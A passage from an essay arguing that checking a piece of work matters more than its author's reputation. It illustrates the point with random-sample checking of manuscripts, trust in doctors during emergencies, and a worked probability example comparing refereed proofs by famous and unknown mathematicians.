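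Checking also takes a lot of work. The finance journal's editor had to send about six invitations for every report that came back. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky estimated that a mathematician's work is 5 percent creative insight and 95 percent checking one's own work, and he thought that more original ideas took more checking. For a large body of work, checking a random sample can reduce the effort. If 5 percent of several hundred manuscripts contain a serious error, a careful check of 60 chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Buzzard's 30 can't be used this way because he chose them by subject.

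Sometimes no check is available. A patient in an emergency can't wait for a second opinion, and she is right to prefer a more able doctor, since ability improves accuracy on average. A record of how accurate a doctor's past diagnoses were would be a better guide, if she had one. She should trust a doctor less if he earns more from one treatment than another.

It is reasonable to defer to ability in such cases, but the author's reputation matters less once someone has checked the work. Suppose 95 percent of a famous mathematician's new proofs are correct, compared with 70 percent of an unknown mathematician's. A referee approves every correct proof and one in ten of the wrong ones. A proof she approves has about a 99.5 percent chance of being correct if the famous mathematician wrote it and a 96 percent chance if the unknown did. The unknown's checked proof is therefore slightly more likely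 to be correct than the famous mathematician's unchecked one. If the referee approved only one wrong proof in a thousand, both probabilities would be above 99.9 percent, and the author's reputation would hardly matter.
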